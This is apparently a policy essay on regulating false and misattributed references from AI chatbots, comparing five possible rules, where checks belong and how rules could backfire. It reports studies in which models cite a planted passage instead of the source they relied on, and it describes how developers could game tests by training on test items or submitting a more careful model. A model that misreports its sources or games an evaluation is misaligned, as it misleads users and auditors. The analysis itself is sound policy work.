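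Even when a model retrieves sources, the page it cites may not be the one it used. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated an experiment by Wallat and colleagues, who had planted a phrase from a model's answer in a different passage. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

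The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of statements in answers to questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in answers based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan call these citations unfaithful, but their experiment, like the original, doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search, with rewards for correct answers. None was clearly better, and the study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. A company that wants its citations to reflect what the model used will probably have to train the model for that separately.

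So a law could already require companies to show a page that supports a claim, but it couldn't yet require them to show what the model relied on.

### Could a regulator verify compliance?

A regulator can check whether a chatbot's references exist by asking it a thousand questions and looking up the references it gives, without the company's help. The regulator needs access to the company's systems to check a log of retrieved pages. It needs the model, the training data and a great deal of computing power to check an estimate of which training documents influenced an answer.

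Even the simple test's results can go out of date quickly. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference-checking software on 2,526 real and false references. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the real references. In the same test in September, it wrongly flagged 15.4%, apparently because the online service had changed. In a smaller experiment, rewording the instructions changed a model's rate of false alarms by 10 to 37 percentage points.

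A regulator could deal with this by recording the chatbot's version, the date and the exact wording of each test, and by repeating the tests without warning. This is routine inspection work. The tests would provide good evidence of what a chatbot tells its users, but no evidence of which training documents led to its answers.

### Are the benefits worth the cost?

Wachter argues that companies won't solve the problem voluntarily. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), she says current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful. Its proposals include building fact-checking and confidence scores into a model's outputs.

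The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, opposes California's SB 574, which it says would make senior lawyers verify every citation by their partners and staff. It argues that this would make legal services more expensive, and that courts can already punish lawyers who file invented cases. By the same reasoning, the law should penalise AI companies for false references and let the companies choose how to prevent them. But penalties have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases, and AI companies have so far faced few penalties.

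Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives a reason to doubt another objection, that better models will soon make any rule unnecessary. The researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and reported that the newer models still hallucinate, often more than the older ones.

Whether the fifth premise is true depends mostly on what the rule requires. Looking up a title costs very little, but estimating the influence of billions of documents could be very expensive.

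### Five possible rules

| Rule | Invented references | Corrupted references | Miscitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every claim to training documents | Not caught, because they have influential documents too | Not caught reliably | Not caught |
| Keep auditable training data records | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Log and show retrieved sources | Caught if the reference is missing from the log | Caught if someone compares the reference with the page | Easier for a reader to catch, because the page is at hand |
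| Check that each reference exists before displaying it | Mostly caught | Caught if the check covers authors, year and journal as well as the title | Not caught |
| Publish tested error and abstention rates | Counted, but not caught individually | Counted if the test covers them | Counted only if someone reads the sources |

The first rule is the most demanding and would catch the least. A company could comply by listing thousands of documents, or by choosing whichever method produced the most convenient list. It would also have to show users pieces of its training data, some of which contain personal information. A competitor could work out what the company had collected by asking enough questions. Small developers would struggle to pay for the index, although smaller models need less computation. The rule suits open-weight models badly because anyone can download one and train it on more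 data, and the original developer has no record of that data.

Auditable training data records fit open-weight models much better. The developer can complete the record before releasing the model, and anyone who trains it further can add to the record. An auditor can inspect trade secrets and personal data in confidence, as Kochetkov proposes. But a developer could evade the rule by buying a collection of undocumented origin or training on another model's text, and then recording only the seller or that model.

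Longpre and colleagues warn that an overly burdensome standard could favour large companies, which is a good reason to hold small developers to a simpler one. They also point out that disclosing its data makes a company more likely to be sued, and suggest a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose. The protection would have to be narrow. Otherwise, by the time authors learned that a company had used their work, they would already have lost the right to sue over it.

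A duty to log and show retrieved sources would apply to whoever runs the search tool. Someone who only publishes a model's parameters has no searches to log. Even a small company can afford to keep a basic log, though saving a copy of every page costs more. Privacy is a bigger concern, since a person's questions may reveal an illness or a legal dispute. The law would need to limit how long companies keep the logs and who can read them. A log could also reveal how a company ranks pages, but a regulator could review that part confidentially.

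The easiest way to avoid this duty is not to search, because an answer from memory produces no log. The rule should also require a notice when the system has retrieved nothing. A company might also find a plausible page after the model has answered and present it as the source. An inspector could detect this if the log records when each step happened.

Checking that a reference exists needs no access to training data and reveals almost no trade secrets. The company can protect privacy by sending the database only the title, not the user's question. Checking is also cheap enough for small developers. Rao and colleagues' link checker is only 83 lines of code, and several large databases of scholarly papers are free to search. Court decisions are harder to check because many are in closed databases. Princeton CITP suggests that courts consider making all reported decisions free to access, which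 would help both checking software and people without lawyers. The duty to check would fall on companies that run chatbots, not on developers that only release open-weight models.

A company could game this rule by replacing each invented reference with the most similar real paper. Every reference would then pass, but users would get miscitations, which are much harder to detect than invented references. To prevent this, the rule should require the company to remove or label any reference that fails the check, and to treat any replacement as a new source that needs its own evidence.

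The law would also have to define an invented reference. Some checkers flag a real paper cited with the wrong conference or year, while others ignore such mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of definition changed which checker ranked first, and conferences have not agreed on one. A wrong page number does not justify the same response as a nonexistent paper, so a legal duty could reasonably cover only references that match no recognisable work.

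Publishing error and abstention rates would help customers choose between products and leave companies free to decide how to improve, though it would not correct any particular answer. Companies should have to publish both rates, because a model can reduce its errors by declining most requests. A company could also train its model on the test questions or submit a more careful version than the one it sells, so an independent body should write new questions for each round and test the product that the public uses.

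Anyone can test an open-weight model, though the results may not hold once someone modifies it. Testing raises few privacy or trade-secret problems, because the tester needs only the model's answers. Finding miscitations is expensive, because experts have to read the cited papers. A small developer may not be able to afford that, so a public body might have to pay for it.

### At the model's output or at publication?

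A company could check references before showing them to a user, or a publisher could check them when an author submits a paper, but the same software would give very different results in the two cases.

Suppose a checker catches every invented reference and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. It checks 1,000 references from a chatbot answering from memory, 30% of them invented, and 1,000 from published papers, 0.3% of them invented.

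| | Chatbot's references | Published references |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, all flagged | 300 | 3 |
| Real | 700 | 997 |
| Real but wrongly flagged | 7 | About 10 |
| Total flags | 307 | About 13 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 23% |

The checker works equally well in both columns, but in published papers its false alarms outnumber the invented references. At the rates Zhao and colleagues estimated for their four collections, between 17% and 66% of flagged references would be invented.

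The advantage of checking at the output would shrink if models invented fewer references. If only 5% of a chatbot's references were invented, 84% of the flags would be correct. But assuming equal error rates probably overstates the accuracy of the publisher's check, because human authors cite more of the works that databases cover badly, while models tend to cite well-known papers.

Real checkers make far more mistakes than this imaginary one. The independent checkers that Kim and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of real references. The checker with the 4% rate only tested whether an identifier worked, and missed nearly four-fifths of the false references. Most of the others were language models judging each reference from memory. The following figures combine Kim and colleagues' results for two of these models with different shares of false references.

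| Model | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 30% are false | Flags that are right if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 71% | 10% |

Letting the models look references up in databases did not automatically help. They caught nearly all the false references but also flagged 43% to 48% of the real ones, because they tended to treat a missing record in a single database as proof of invention. Kim and colleagues did much better with a two-stage design, in which their own software compared each reference with several databases and a language model examined only the uncertain cases. The best version caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They developed the software alongside the test, so it may do less well elsewhere. Even at that accuracy,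 only about 7% of the references it flagged would be false in a collection where 0.3% of all references are false.

A wrong flag also does more damage at publication. A chatbot can search again or add a label before anyone sees the reference. Once an author has submitted a paper, Kim and colleagues write, a flag becomes "an accusation against a named author". ICLR (2026) reports that its checker had a significant rate of false alarms, such as flagging real papers because the authors had translated their titles into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference before the organisers rejected any, and authors could appeal.

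This suggests that a legal duty to check references automatically should apply to the model's output, where a flag is usually right and a wrong one does little harm. Publishers still need their own checks, because authors can use open-weight models that nobody supervises or copy references from other papers. ACL, which runs leading conferences on language technology, found citations of non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting.

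Courts could avoid many false alarms by making lawyers supply a copy of each case they cite or a link to it. A real but obscure case would then not look invented just because the court's software couldn't find it. Walter (2026) proposes that lawyers submit copies, which software would check at the time of filing. Another article in the National Law Review recommends requiring links, because nobody can link to an invented case in an authoritative database. The copy or link would have to come from a source the court trusts, since Mata's lawyers filed copies of fake opinions that ChatGPT had written.

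### How a rule could backfire

A duty to provide sources might lead companies to provide more links of lower quality. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from AI systems with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a closer analysis of about 800 conversations, citations irrelevant to the claim were correlated with preference nearly as strongly as citations that supported it (0.273 and 0.285 on the same scale). This doesn't show that the citations caused the preference, since better answers may have contained more citations of both kinds.

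A separate experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), is more reassuring. Participants trusted answers with a citation more than answers without one, but five citations produced no more trust than one, and random citations produced less trust than valid ones. Readers evidently notice some bad citations. Even so, a company that wants to please users already has a reason to add links without checking them carefully, and a law that only required links would give it another reason to do so.

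More links don't make each one more reliable either. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 returned an average of 46.4 links per question, and 8.5% of them were dead. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an average of 10.7, and 4.2% were dead. A regulator should therefore measure the share of claims that the linked pages support, not the number of links.

A fine for every invented reference could leave users with fewer useful answers. If a company gains 1 cent from each correct reference and pays 9 cents for each invented one, it will train the model to withhold any reference less than 90% likely to be correct. The stricter test scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose would create the same incentive. Withholding these references helps a user who would copy them straight into a court filing, but it hurts a researcher who would gladly spend a minute checking a reference that has a 60% chance of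 being real. A rule that let companies show uncertain references with a clear warning would serve both.

Checking references against databases could also make models less likely to cite work that the databases cover badly, such as research in languages other than English. This would worsen a tendency that may already exist, since Zhao and colleagues found that even the real references in papers with invented ones favour productive and highly cited authors. If companies treated every unlisted work as invented, the authors whom Radu and Rocher want to protect would lose still more credit. The warning should therefore read "not found in these databases" rather than "this work does not exist".

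Finally, a reader might take "verified" to mean that a paper supports the claim, when the software has checked only that the paper exists. Longpre and colleagues warn that a poor data standard could create a "false sense of security", and so could a "verified" label. A label such as "This paper exists, but we have not checked whether it supports this sentence" is clumsy, but it would remind the reader to open the paper.
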